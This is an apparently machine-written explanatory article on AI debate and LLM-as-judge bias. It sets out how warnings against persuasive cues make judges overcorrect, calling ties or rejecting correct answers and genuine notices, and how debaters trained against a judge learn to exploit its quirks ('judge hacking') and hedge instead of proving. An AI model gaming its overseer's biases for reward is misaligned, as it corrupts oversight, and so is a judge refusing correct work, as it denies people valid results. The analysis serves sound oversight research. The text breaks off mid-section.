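# Overcorrection and debater adaptation when judges are trained to distrust rhetoric

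## How debate judges come to distrust rhetoric

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose answers are too difficult for their supervisors to check directly. Two models argue for different answers to the same question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and decides which side won. Developers can use the verdict as a reward in training, which teaches the models to argue in whatever way wins. Length, a confident tone, citations and tidy formatting can all sway judges regardless of whether an argument is true, so developers instruct or train judges to discount these features. But a judge that distrusts confident, well-explained arguments may reject correct ones, and models trained against such a judge may learn to imitate the style it now rewards.

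### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described the original game. Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a judge deciding where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement gives the judge a fact they had overlooked, and they never have to survey every consideration for and against both places.

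The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a debater does best by telling the truth and backing it with the strongest arguments. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters would then convince judges with subtle arguments and counterpoints "rather than misleading salesmanship". They thought the claim had to be tested by experiment in each setting.

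Experiments partly support the idea that debate helps judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% when they judged claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Results for weaker AI judges were mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of a strong debater with a weaker judge on code and logic problems. A critic's objections helped the judge in three pairings. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarize the objections as testimony instead of checking them.

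### How a verdict becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and adjusting the model to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) applied this to debate at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. One model played both Alice, who solved a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticized the solution. A weaker model, the judge, voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The judge did not change during training, so the debaters could keep gaining reward from any consistent error in its votes.

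Best-of-N selection applies a similar pressure without changing the model. The model writes N candidate arguments, the judge or another scorer rates them, and only the highest-rated one enters the debate. Researchers sometimes use it as a stand-in for debate training that takes less compute. A larger N raises the chance of finding a sound argument, but also of finding one that happens to suit a quirk of the judge.

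A reward model is trained to score answers, usually from examples of which answers people preferred. Irving and colleagues already expected to need something like it because human time is expensive. People would judge some debates, and a model trained to predict their verdicts would judge the rest. If people prefer longer arguments, a reward model that predicts their preferences well will score longer arguments higher. Carro and colleagues call it judge hacking when debaters exploit such biases.

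### Presentation cues and their effect on judges

A presentation cue is a feature of how someone puts an argument, as distinct from what the argument claims. The most systematic measurements come from JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark that Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built to cover twelve kinds of bias. Seven of them concern the surface of a response:

- length;
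- authority, meaning citations and references to experts or texts;
- beauty, meaning attractive formatting;
- assertiveness, as in "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9";
- sycophancy, meaning agreement with the user or flattery;
- sentiment, meaning emotional tone;
- concreteness, meaning specific figures and technical terms.

The other five concern the setting or the speaker: the order of the responses, a claim that most people favour one of them, a phrase between them that suggests second thoughts, mentions of gender, and mentions of race.

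For the surface cues, Zhou and colleagues took pairs of responses in which people had already marked one as better. A language model rewrote both, removing the cue from the better response and adding it to the worse one. A second, stronger model discarded pairs in which the rewriting had changed which response was better. The benchmark takes the pairs that a judge got right before the rewriting and reports the share that the judge gets wrong afterwards. Excluding the pairs that the judge already got wrong separates its attraction to the cue from ignorance of the subject.

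| Judge | Length | Authority | Assertiveness | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.0% | 28.2% | 35.3% | 41.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.2% | 20.9% | 23.3% | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 10.6% | 11.6% | 17.6% |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 11.2% | 3.1% | 5.9% | 22.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 (reward model) | 38.2% | 6.3% | 20.7% | 35.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | 15.5% | 3.6% | 6.3% | 20.4% |

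*Share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong once the worse response carried the cue, from Zhou and colleagues.*

Citations and confidence moved the stronger judges much less than formatting did. Accuracy on unaltered pairs was a poor guide to how easily the cues swayed a judge. The two reward models in the table were each right about 83% of the time on those pairs, yet across all the cues that applied to them, one lost twice as many correct verdicts as the other. All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and the figures for the best of them overstate the effect of the cues, because many of their verdicts also changed from wrong to right. Over the whole benchmark, Claude-3.7-Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, compared with 1,087 and 118 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

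In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested people on debates, where, unlike in JudgeBiasBench, an opponent can object. Two models accused different suspects in a detective story with a known culprit. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to be wordy, use professional jargon, contain logical fallacies or rely on what the reader had heard first. Among 369 participants, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side, whether that side was right or wrong. Estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant on its own.

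Two features of the design probably enlarged the effect. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulations that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges, and they left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never answered the new wording. The techniques also go beyond presentation because they include fallacies, which are faults in the argument itself. Zhou and colleagues count a judge's failure to notice a fallacy as an error of competence.

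Some people discount rhetoric without being told to. Of the participants who saw a manipulated debate, 30% correctly identified the side using rhetoric, and they had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other participants. They were asked about this after giving their verdict, so some may have rejected a side first and then found fault with its style. The side using rhetoric was accusing the true culprit in half of the manipulated debates, and marking it down for style would have been a mistake in those cases.

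### Three ways to make a judge distrust rhetoric

The simplest method is a written instruction. Kenton and colleagues gave their judge a prompt that included the line "Ignore persuasive language". The prompt also had a stricter rule for citations. If Alice relied on an advanced theorem or a paper without proving the result in full, the judge had to mark her solution incorrect, because she might be citing something that did not exist. This is a sensible defence against invented references, but a correct answer that rests on a real theorem can lose, even though the prompt also includes an instruction to decide by the final answer.

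A second method trains the judge on pairs in which the better-presented answer is wrong. Zhou and colleagues kept the good response in each pair and had GPT-4o write additional bad ones, with subtle errors and a conspicuous cue. In one example, the task is to give 2 plus 2 "but spooky". The good response gives 4 in a spooky voice, and the added one says the answer is "undoubtedly" 666. The judge earns a reward for choosing correctly. For Qwen2.5-7B, this training cut the share of correct verdicts that cues overturned from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without these pairs cut it only to 20.7%.

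Another result suggests that the judge learned to do more than ignore the cues. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B was right on 71.8% of the ordinary pairs and 61.4% of the pairs with cues. Afterwards it was right on 72.1% and 77.4%. A judge that had merely stopped noticing polish should do about equally well on both. In both the training and test pairs, the injected surface cue is always on the worse answer, so a judge can score well by treating polish as a sign of error. The benchmark has no pairs with a surface cue added to the better answer, where that habit would lead to mistakes. Zhou and colleagues do warn against training on too many pairs with cues. When these were as numerous as the ordinary pairs, agreement with human preferences on a separate benchmark, RMB, fell to 53.2%, from 61.6% with none.

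The third method limits or penalizes the cue itself. Kenton and colleagues set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words on the critic's turn and subtracted a penalty proportional to the excess. They did this because, in early runs without a limit, Bob's criticisms grew long and won on almost every problem. The equivalent for a reward model is to subtract a fixed amount from the score for each additional word. Such a limit does not depend on the judge, but it restricts useful words as well as padding.

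### Why the same cue can mislead and inform

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their word limits kept the critic from explaining subtle errors in enough depth, even where a longer explanation might have helped the judge. A full explanation is longer than a bare assertion because it includes the steps a judge needs to check it. In the detective study, the wordy speeches included an additional supporting reason, so they differed in content as well as length. To isolate a stylistic cue, a researcher has to hold the content fixed, as *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) does by comparing equivalent answers with and without citation-like dressing.

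Confidence can also be evidence that a speaker is right, because speakers who know the answer often sound sure. A listener who can check nothing else should give it some weight, depending on how often wrong speakers also sound sure. Suppose 80% of correct arguments and 60% of incorrect ones have a confident tone. A judge who starts at even odds and hears a confident argument should put the chance that it is correct at 80/(80 + 60), or about 57%. A judge who jumps to 90% is too trusting. One who ignores tone stays at 50% and loses a little information, while one who drops to 40% treats weak evidence of truth as evidence of error.

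Among language models the gap may be small. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models privately rate their chances of winning policy debates. The average rating rose from 72.9% at the opening to 83.3% at the close, and in 61.7% of debates both sides put their own chances at 75% or more. These ratings come from 2025 models and do not measure how confident the speeches sounded, but they do show that a debater's estimate of its own chances is a weak guide to which side is ahead.

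### A correct answer that loses

An invented debate about whether a tenant gave notice in time shows how distrust can go wrong. The lease ends on 31 August and requires at least 60 days' notice. The landlord received the tenant's letter on 3 July.

The first debater answers that the notice was definitely late, because there are 28 days from 3 July to 31 July and 31 more in August, which makes 59, one short of the required 60. The second debater writes only that the notice was probably in time, since early July to the end of August is roughly two months. The judge has been told to be wary of certainty and lengthy argument, so it takes the first answer for a sales pitch and the second for candour, and rules that the notice was in time.

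The first debater was right but lost because the answer had features that the judge had learned to suspect. This is overcorrection, in which correcting one error of judgment causes another. The judge only needed to check the count of days, but the count helped make the answer look like rhetoric.

Using the verdict as a training reward creates a second problem, because it rewards the winning debater's "probably" and "roughly" and not the losing debater's arithmetic. Over many such debates, training would teach debaters on both sides to hedge more and count days less often. This is debater adaptation, a change in how debaters argue that comes from optimizing them against one particular judge. Even a debater with the correct answer would then write that the notice was probably late and leave out the calculation that proves it.

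## What overcorrection is: a moved threshold or a misweighted cue

The judge in the lease dispute could have reached its wrong verdict in two ways. It might have become harder to convince overall, so that even a sound count of days did not meet its threshold. Or it might have treated the first debater's certainty as a sign of error, without raising its standard for the second debater. Developers would fix the first fault by lowering the threshold, and the second by stopping the judge from counting certainty against a speaker. Accuracy alone does not distinguish these faults, but a pair of measures from psychology partly does.

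### Discrimination and threshold

Signal detection theory describes how people decide when the evidence is uncertain. Applied to a judge, it assumes that every argument leaves an impression of some strength. Correct arguments leave stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap, so some incorrect arguments seem stronger than some correct ones. The judge accepts any argument whose impression is stronger than a threshold. The distance between the two groups is the judge's discrimination. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, stresses that no particular threshold is the right one, and that instructions and incentives can move it.

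Two shares are enough to estimate both quantities. H is the share of correct arguments that the judge accepts, and F is the share of incorrect arguments that it accepts. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

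d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The quantity d′, pronounced "d-prime", measures discrimination. It is zero for a judge that accepts correct and incorrect arguments equally often. The quantity c measures the threshold, and is negative when the judge leans towards accepting and positive when it leans towards rejecting. Both formulas assume that the judge's impressions of correct and incorrect arguments form bell curves of equal width. If they don't, moving the threshold alone can change d′, so a small difference in d′ may not reflect a difference in discrimination.

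Suppose a judge accepts 85% of correct arguments and 40% of incorrect ones. After its developers warn it about persuasive language, those rates fall to 60% and 15%.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct arguments accepted (H) | 85% | 60% |
| Incorrect arguments accepted (F) | 40% | 15% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| Threshold (c) | −0.39 | +0.39 |
| Balanced accuracy | 72.5% | 72.5% |
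| Score on a test of persuasive wrong answers only | 60% | 85% |

*An invented example. Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's scores on correct and on incorrect arguments.*

Out of 100 correct and 100 incorrect arguments, this judge rejects 25 more of each after the warning, so it is no better at telling them apart. Developers who tested the judge only on persuasive incorrect arguments would see its score rise by 25 points and conclude that the warning had worked.

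With the same discrimination and a threshold of zero, the judge would accept 74% of correct arguments and 26% of incorrect ones, for a balanced accuracy of 74%. The judge started out too credulous, with a threshold below zero, and the warning moved the threshold equally far above zero. Half that shift would have brought the threshold to zero and slightly improved balanced accuracy.

Balanced accuracy weights the two kinds of error equally, but one is often worse than the other. If the judge sees equal numbers of correct and incorrect arguments, the share of accepted arguments that are correct rises from 68% to 80% after the warning. Someone who could lose a great deal by acting on a false argument could reasonably prefer the warned judge. Courts make this choice when they require proof beyond reasonable doubt. A higher threshold is an overcorrection only when rejecting more correct arguments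 does more harm than rejecting more incorrect ones prevents.

### The same warning on two models

A model that decides whether to act on a message also has a threshold, and *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, a 2026 paper on when language models act, measures it with the same two formulas. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the figures needed to calculate whether a warning moves that threshold. It tested five models on 196 false notices and a genuine counterpart to each. The models had simulated tools for making payments, submitting details or changing a calendar, and one version of the test included a short warning about misinformation.

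The warning reduced the share of genuine notices that Gemini-3.6-Flash acted on from 89% to 48%, and the share of false ones from 29% to 7%. If acting counts as acceptance, c rose from −0.34 to +0.76, d′ fell from 1.78 to 1.43, and balanced accuracy fell from 80% to 70.5%. A test with only false notices would make the warning look successful, because it cut harmful actions by about three quarters.

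The same warning improved Gemma-2-27B, which had acted on most notices, genuine or false. After the warning, it acted on 92% of genuine notices, down from 99%, and 52% of false ones, down from 72%, which raised its balanced accuracy from 63.5% to 70%. Its threshold also rose, from −1.45 to −0.73, but it had started so low that the model still leaned credulous. Whether a warning overcorrects therefore depends partly on the judge's initial threshold.

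Kanaan and colleagues also asked each model to rate a notice's credibility before acting. The warning made these ratings better at separating false notices from genuine ones, even though Gemini's actions distinguished between them less well. A developer who checked only the ratings would have missed the overcorrection.

Some warnings improve discrimination. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), people who read a full briefing on misinformation strategies became more sceptical of false claims but not of true ones. The chance that they ranked a true claim above a false one rose from 76% to 80%, equivalent to a rise in d′ from about 1.0 to 1.2. The gain is small, and the average gap between their ratings of true and false claims did not change significantly.

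### The weight a cue deserves

A threshold applies to every argument, but a misweighted cue affects only some. We need to know the right weight for a confident tone before we can say that a judge gives it the wrong one. The right weight comes from the cue's likelihood ratio, which is the share of correct arguments that have the cue divided by the share of incorrect arguments that have it.

If 80% of correct answers and 50% of incorrect answers are confident, the ratio is 0.80/0.50, or 1.6. A confident tone should then multiply the odds that an answer is correct by 1.6, which turns even odds into a probability of 62%. Only 20% of correct answers are hesitant, against 50% of incorrect ones, so hesitation multiplies the odds by 0.4 and turns even odds into 29%. A judge would be right to ignore a cue with a ratio of exactly 1, because it is uninformative, and to count a cue against the speaker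 only if its ratio is below 1.

A judge might put the odds that an argument is correct at 1.5 to 1 based on the content alone. Its conclusion then depends on how it treats the tone.

| Judge | Confident argument | Hesitant argument |
|---|---|---|
| Gives tone its proper weight | 2.4 to 1, accepts | 0.6 to 1, rejects |
| Ignores tone | 1.5 to 1, accepts | 1.5 to 1, accepts |
| Counts confidence against the speaker | 0.94 to 1, rejects | 3.75 to 1, accepts |
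| Ignores tone and demands odds of 2 to 1 | 1.5 to 1, rejects | 1.5 to 1, rejects |

*An invented example. The first three judges accept anything better than even odds. The third divides by the likelihood ratios where it should multiply.*

When nobody knows the ratio well, ignoring tone may be worth the lost information. The judge that counts confidence against the speaker would be more accurate if it ignored tone. The judge that requires odds of 2 to 1 may be too strict, but it favors neither style.

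The ratio also depends on what the judge has already checked. Once a judge has counted the days in the lease dispute, the debater's tone adds no information. The useful ratio compares arguments whose content looks equally strong to the judge, and it will be closer to 1 for a judge that can check more. It also holds only for a fixed set of speakers and changes once debaters learn which tone wins.

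### Finding out which fault a judge has

A researcher can separate the two faults by measuring H and F separately for arguments with and without the cue. If the judge has begun to demand more from everyone, c will rise in both groups, but if it counts the cue against the speaker, c will rise only among arguments that have the cue. The researcher can't tell these cases apart if every argument in the test sounds confident.

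Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Beyond Accuracy*, using detailed accounts of an assistant's work as the cue. Five AI judges reviewed restaurant recommendations that either met all of a user's criteria or violated one. Some recommendations came alone, while others included an account of how the assistant had reached them. The more detailed accounts claimed that the assistant had checked each criterion in turn. The judges could always see customer reviews, including one that revealed the violation if there was one.

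The judges caught nearly every faulty recommendation, with or without a detailed account. But they rejected 39% of the correct recommendations that came alone and 60% of those that came with a detailed account. With the account, accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. Chen and colleagues treat rejection as the positive response. If acceptance is the positive response, as in the formulas above, c rose from 0.94 to 1.59. Their estimate of d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.66, but d′ is imprecise when judges catch almost every faulty recommendation, because a share of exactly 100% has no finite z.

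Chen and colleagues describe the result as a shift in threshold, which is correct for each kind of account taken separately. Across all the recommendations, the judges also misweighted a cue, the presence of an account. The accounts followed the same templates for correct and faulty recommendations, so their presence had a likelihood ratio of 1 and deserved no weight. Yet the judges asked for more support when a recommendation came with a detailed account than when it came alone.

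Part of the explanation was that the reviews in this version of the experiment did not name the restaurants they described. In about 60% of the wrongful rejections, the judge's stated reason was that it could not match reviews to restaurants. Labelling the reviews eliminated that reason and reduced wrongful rejections. With labels, three of the five judges still rejected more correct recommendations as the accounts grew more detailed, often because no review confirmed one of the criteria. Two Claude Opus models showed no reliable effect of detail with or without labels.

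The form of the verdict also limits which faults are possible. A judge that must pick the better of two answers compares its impressions of them, and Stanislaw and Todorov note that this comparison involves no threshold. A judge that demands twice as much support from both debaters will still choose the same winner, unless it can call a tie. If a warning makes such a judge pick worse answers whenever they sound less certain, a misweighted cue is the natural explanation. Kenton and colleagues' judge voted on whether Alice's solution was correct, so it could have either fault.

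### Seven biases and three judges

Most tests of debiased judges use pairs of answers, and many, like JudgeBiasBench, always put the suspect cue on the wrong answer. The clearest recent example is *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), by Yin, Wu and colleagues, which reports large gains from two simple remedies. The first is a warning in the judge's prompt that names and describes the bias. In the second, self-debiasing, the judge examines its first verdict for bias and then decides again.

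Yin and colleagues tested three judges on seven biases, with 500 items for each. Four of the test sets come from *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2025) and cover answer order, answer length, claims that most people prefer one answer, and emotional tone. The three new sets cover authority, confidence and formatting. For these, a language model embellished the wrong answer in each pair and made the correct one plainer. For example, one question is what happens if a phone charges past 100%. The correct answer is that nothing in particular happens, and the wrong answer is that the phone dies, with a citation to a 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al."

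| Judge and method | Authority | Confidence | Formatting | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard prompt | 78.8% | 99.0% | 97.6% | 94.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, warning | 90.6% | 99.0% | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, self-debiasing | 84.4% | 99.4% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, standard prompt | 71.2% | 92.4% | 95.2% | 95.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, warning | 82.8% | 96.0% | 94.6% | 94.4% |
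| gpt-oss-120b, self-debiasing | 82.4% | 96.2% | 97.2% | 95.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B, standard prompt | 51.0% | 92.8% | 91.2% | 76.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B, warning | 74.8% | 96.4% | 90.8% | 75.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B, self-debiasing | 65.6% | 96.2% | 95.6% | 91.6% |

*Share of pairs in which the judge chose the correct answer, from Yin and colleagues.*

Self-debiasing raised the score in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias. The warning raised it in 13, lowered it in seven and left one unchanged. The warning's largest gains were on authority bias, where Claude Opus 4.6 went from 78.8% to 90.6% and Gemma 4 from 51.0% to 74.8%.

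### What a one-sided test leaves open

Only the wrong answers in the authority set have citations, so a judge with no information about phones could score 100% by rejecting whichever answer has one. It could also score 100% on the confidence set by rejecting the more assertive answer.

Such a rule could do badly elsewhere. Suppose again that 80% of correct answers and 50% of incorrect ones are confident, and that one answer's tone does not depend on the other's. When exactly one answer in a pair is confident, that answer is correct 80% of the time. The rule that scores 100% on the confidence set would therefore choose correctly in only 20% of those pairs.

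The warned judges did not follow such a crude rule, or they would have scored 100%. On formatting, the warning lowered all three scores slightly, whereas blanket suspicion of polished answers would have raised them. The gains on authority could come from reading the claims more carefully, giving citations no weight, or counting citations against the answer. Yin and colleagues report accuracy only on the altered pairs. Without scores for the same answers in their original wording, we cannot tell whether the warning only removed the effect of the citations or made the judge overcorrect.

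The wording of the warnings gives some reason for concern. The authority warning ends with an even-handed instruction to ignore whether an answer has references. But it also includes an instruction not to penalize an answer for lacking citations or sounding unsure, with no matching protection for an answer that has citations or sounds certain. Likewise, the confidence warning protects only hesitant answers, and the formatting warning protects only plain ones.

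Yin and colleagues address overcorrection once, when explaining why self-debiasing helped less than the warning on authority. Of the 106 pairs that Claude Opus 4.6 first got wrong, self-debiasing fixed 28 and the warning fixed 62. They attribute the difference to missed corrections and rule out overcorrection, writing that "self-debiasing does not flip a correct judgment to incorrect". The model's totals agree with this, since 394 verdicts were right at first and 28 more make 422 of 500, the reported 84.4%.

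The statement covers self-debiasing on authority but not the warning. Adding the warning's 62 repairs to the original 394 gives 456 correct verdicts, but the reported 90.6% corresponds to 453, so the warning appears to have reversed about three verdicts that were right before, a small loss. The larger limitation is that every correct verdict in this set favours the answer without a citation. A critique aimed at undue respect for citations gives little reason to overturn such a verdict, and a judge with a strong prejudice against citations would also leave it unchanged.

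Six of the seven test sets are one-sided in the same way. For the length set, Yang and colleagues cut each correct answer down to its final number, so the correct answers average 2 tokens (word fragments) and the wrong ones 139. The claim of majority support always favours the worse answer, and the correct answer always has the gloomier tone. Only the order test is two-sided, because it presents each pair in both orders and checks whether the verdict stays the same.

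Wixted describes the same mistake in memory research. If a test contains only faces that participants have studied, a participant who answers "yes" to every face scores 100% without remembering any of them. Adding unfamiliar faces reveals the habit, because that participant wrongly answers "yes" to those too.

Yang and colleagues ran a check of this kind on a different tool, a model that decides whether a judge's verdicts are biased. They trained one version on yes-or-no labels and another on written analyses of the verdicts, then tested both on a new set in which the longer answer was always correct. The version trained on analyses remained accurate, while the version trained on labels fell to zero accuracy because it had learned to treat shorter answers as correct. Its high accuracy on the original test had hidden this problem.

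A comparable check on the authority set would put citations on the correct answer in half of the pairs. Those citations would have to be genuine, because a judge has good reason to distrust an answer that invents its sources. For a fair comparison, the wrong answers would need some genuine but irrelevant citations. If the pairs were otherwise equally difficult, a judge that ignored citations would score about the same on both halves, and one that counted them against the speaker would do worse on the half where the correct answer had them.

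## When instructions to ignore presentation hide differences in explanation

Yin and colleagues' judges had to choose one of two answers. A judge that may also call a tie can use that option to avoid being swayed. A tie is the right verdict when two answers differ only in their citations, but it hides a real difference when one answer is better explained. This failure is called resolution loss. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, from September 2026, introduced TraceJudgeBench, a benchmark that measures both outcomes.

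### The pairs and their human labels

Each pair in TraceJudgeBench contains two answers to the same question. Usually one is plain and the other has citation-like elements, such as source titles, citation markers or a block of retrieved snippets. Most of the questions come from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several passages. Others come from FinQA, which requires calculations from financial reports.

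In the equal-content pairs, the citations add no new facts. For example, one question is whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. Both answers say yes and give the same evidence, but the cited one also repeats its source sentences in a separate block. The correct verdict is a tie. In the correctness conflicts, only one answer is right.

The moderate pairs test explanation: both answers reach the same correct conclusion, but the cited one omits a necessary step. For example, both answers in one pair say that the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled in Coahuila, Mexico, and give evidence about a people called the Mascogos, but only the plain answer includes the fact that links the Mascogos to the Black Seminoles. A set of soft pairs has a smaller gap, with the plain answer only slightly more specific.

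Two graduate students compared 100 moderate and 100 soft pairs without knowing the expected verdicts. Both preferred the plain answer in 91 of the moderate pairs and called the other nine ties. They called nearly all the soft pairs ties.

### Five levels of warning

The researchers gave the judges five versions of the prompt, each stricter about presentation than the one before.

| Level | Instruction to the judge |
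|---|---|
| L0 | Choose the better answer overall, or a tie if they are equally good. |
| L1 | Do the same, but don't prefer an answer merely because it looks cited. |
| L2 | Ignore citation format, length and polish unless they affect correctness or add necessary information. |
| L3 | Judge correctness first. If both answers are equally correct, prefer the one with more complete support or more specific reasoning. |
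| L4 | Call a tie if both answers reach the same correct conclusion, even if one explains it better. |

*The TraceJudgeBench prompts, paraphrased.*

L4 requires a tie on every moderate pair, so a judge that calls a tie on one is following its instructions. The researchers use L4 as a stress test and do not recommend it. L2 and L3 are closer to the instructions that developers normally write, and L3 explicitly allows a better explanation to decide the verdict. A judge that calls a tie on a moderate pair at L3 is more cautious than its prompt requires.

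### What the warnings fixed

With no warning in the prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the cited answer in 85.8% of comparisons between equal HotpotQA answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 50.9%, and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 47.2%. Almost all their other verdicts were ties. With a strict prompt, all three judges called a tie every time.

In the soft pairs, the same attraction led judges to choose slightly worse answers. At L0, GPT-5.5 chose the worse, cited answer in 50.5% of comparisons, DeepSeek in 24.5% and Claude in 10.0%. With the mildest warning (L1), all three rates fell to zero.

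The preference was mainly for source names. GPT-5.5 preferred an answer with only source titles or labels added in 58.8% of comparisons. When the answer included the evidence text without naming its source, GPT-5.5 chose the plain answer in 83.8%. Answers padded with no substance lost 99.5% of the time, so length does not explain the preference.

### What the warnings cost

The moderate pairs show what happened to real differences in explanation as the prompts became stricter.

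| Judge | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 97.5% | 91.0% | 71.5% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5% | 96.5% | 82.5% | 79.0% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 97.5% | 89.5% | 90.0% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100.0% | 99.5% | 97.0% | 43.0% | 52.0% |

*Share of comparisons in which the judge chose the better-explained answer. Each judge saw all 100 moderate pairs in both orders.*

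Without a warning, every judge chose the better explanation at least 99.5% of the time. Citations on the weaker answer rarely misled the judges, so the warnings had little to correct. By L3, Claude chose the better explanation in 71.5% of comparisons and DeepSeek in 79.0%. Nearly all the verdicts that changed became ties, and the weaker answer won at most 2% of comparisons at any level.

Some of these ties were reasonable. A judge that agreed with the two annotators on every pair would choose the plain answer 91% of the time and call a tie on the rest. Claude's 91.0% at L2 therefore doesn't clearly show a loss, but DeepSeek's 82.5% probably does.

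At L3, the models' ties rarely matched the annotators'. Claude called a tie on 42 of the 100 pairs, but the annotators called a tie on only five of those. For DeepSeek, it was five of 33. Choosing pairs at random would have matched the annotators nearly as often, since they called a tie on 9% of all pairs. Claude's ties were also unstable. They made up 28.5% of its comparisons across both orders, so on most of the 42 pairs it called a tie in one order and chose one answer as better in the other.

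The loss also varied with the material. In 50 FinQA pairs, the cited answer left out a step of the arithmetic. At L3, Claude still chose the better answer 94% of the time, but DeepSeek did so only 46% of the time. With a reworded L3 prompt, Claude chose the better answer 91% of the time. When instead told to call a tie whenever the final answers matched, Claude did so every time.

### Three meanings of a tie

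A tie on an equal-content pair is correct. On a soft pair, a tie may show good calibration, because people hesitate there too. On a moderate pair where people agree that one answer is better, a tie is a loss of resolution. A developer who looks only at the equal-content pairs would give a perfect score to both L4 and a judge that called everything a tie.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. At a setting where the judges kept the same verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits, they changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that human annotators said altered how far the claim went. A judge that is stable under changes of style may therefore still miss a change of substance.

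Ties in people's preferences between models are also hard to interpret. In public "arena" evaluations, users compare answers from two models and may declare a draw. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that draws were more likely on very easy questions (risk ratio 1.37) and on highly objective ones (1.35). Many draws may therefore reflect the question more than any equality between the models.

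Forbidding ties, however, can make the winner depend on the order in which the candidates appear. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare news summaries of similar length. When the judges had to pick a winner, reversing the order of the summaries changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Judges were most consistent when they wrote an analysis first and could then call a tie on each of four criteria. But with this method they named the same winner in both orders in only 8.9% to 29.2% of comparisons, compared with 36.8% to 73.3% when they wrote the analysis but could not call ties. The study had no human labels, so it cannot show whether the additional ties are correct or hide real differences.

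### What the moderate pairs leave untested

In a moderate pair, the better explanation is always the plain one, so prejudice against citations cannot account for the fall at L3. More likely, the judges set their threshold too high and began to require a larger difference between the two answers before naming a winner.

The design doesn't test whether a warned judge would reject an answer with citations when it has the better explanation. The results on equal-content pairs are somewhat reassuring, since the strict prompts produced ties and almost no wins for the plain answer.

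The judges could still tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers report accuracy of 93.0% or above on clear correctness conflicts, and describe it as mostly high in the reverse pairs too, where the correct answer had the citations. The evidence for the reverse pairs is thinner, because the paper's detailed figures, from 93.0% to 98.0%, cover pairs in which the plain answer was correct. Those figures also come from a two-step method that the researchers designed as a fix. The full results for the strict prompts are in a supplement.

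### Judging a record of each answer

Two answers can tie even when the judge is able to tell them apart. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score answers separately on a scale from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different scores, and about two thirds of pairs tied. When Landesberg then showed it the answers side by side, GPT-5 picked a winner in 97.9% of 3,662 pairs that had tied although reference scores favoured one answer, with an accuracy of 78.5%.

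The repair in TraceJudgeBench, called TRACE, also changes what the judge compares. It takes two calls to the model:

1. The model rewrites both answers as records with fixed fields for the final answer, the supporting facts, the reasoning that links them, missing or weakened support, unsupported claims and remaining uncertainty. It leaves out source titles, citation markers and other display.
2. The model compares the two records without seeing the original answers.

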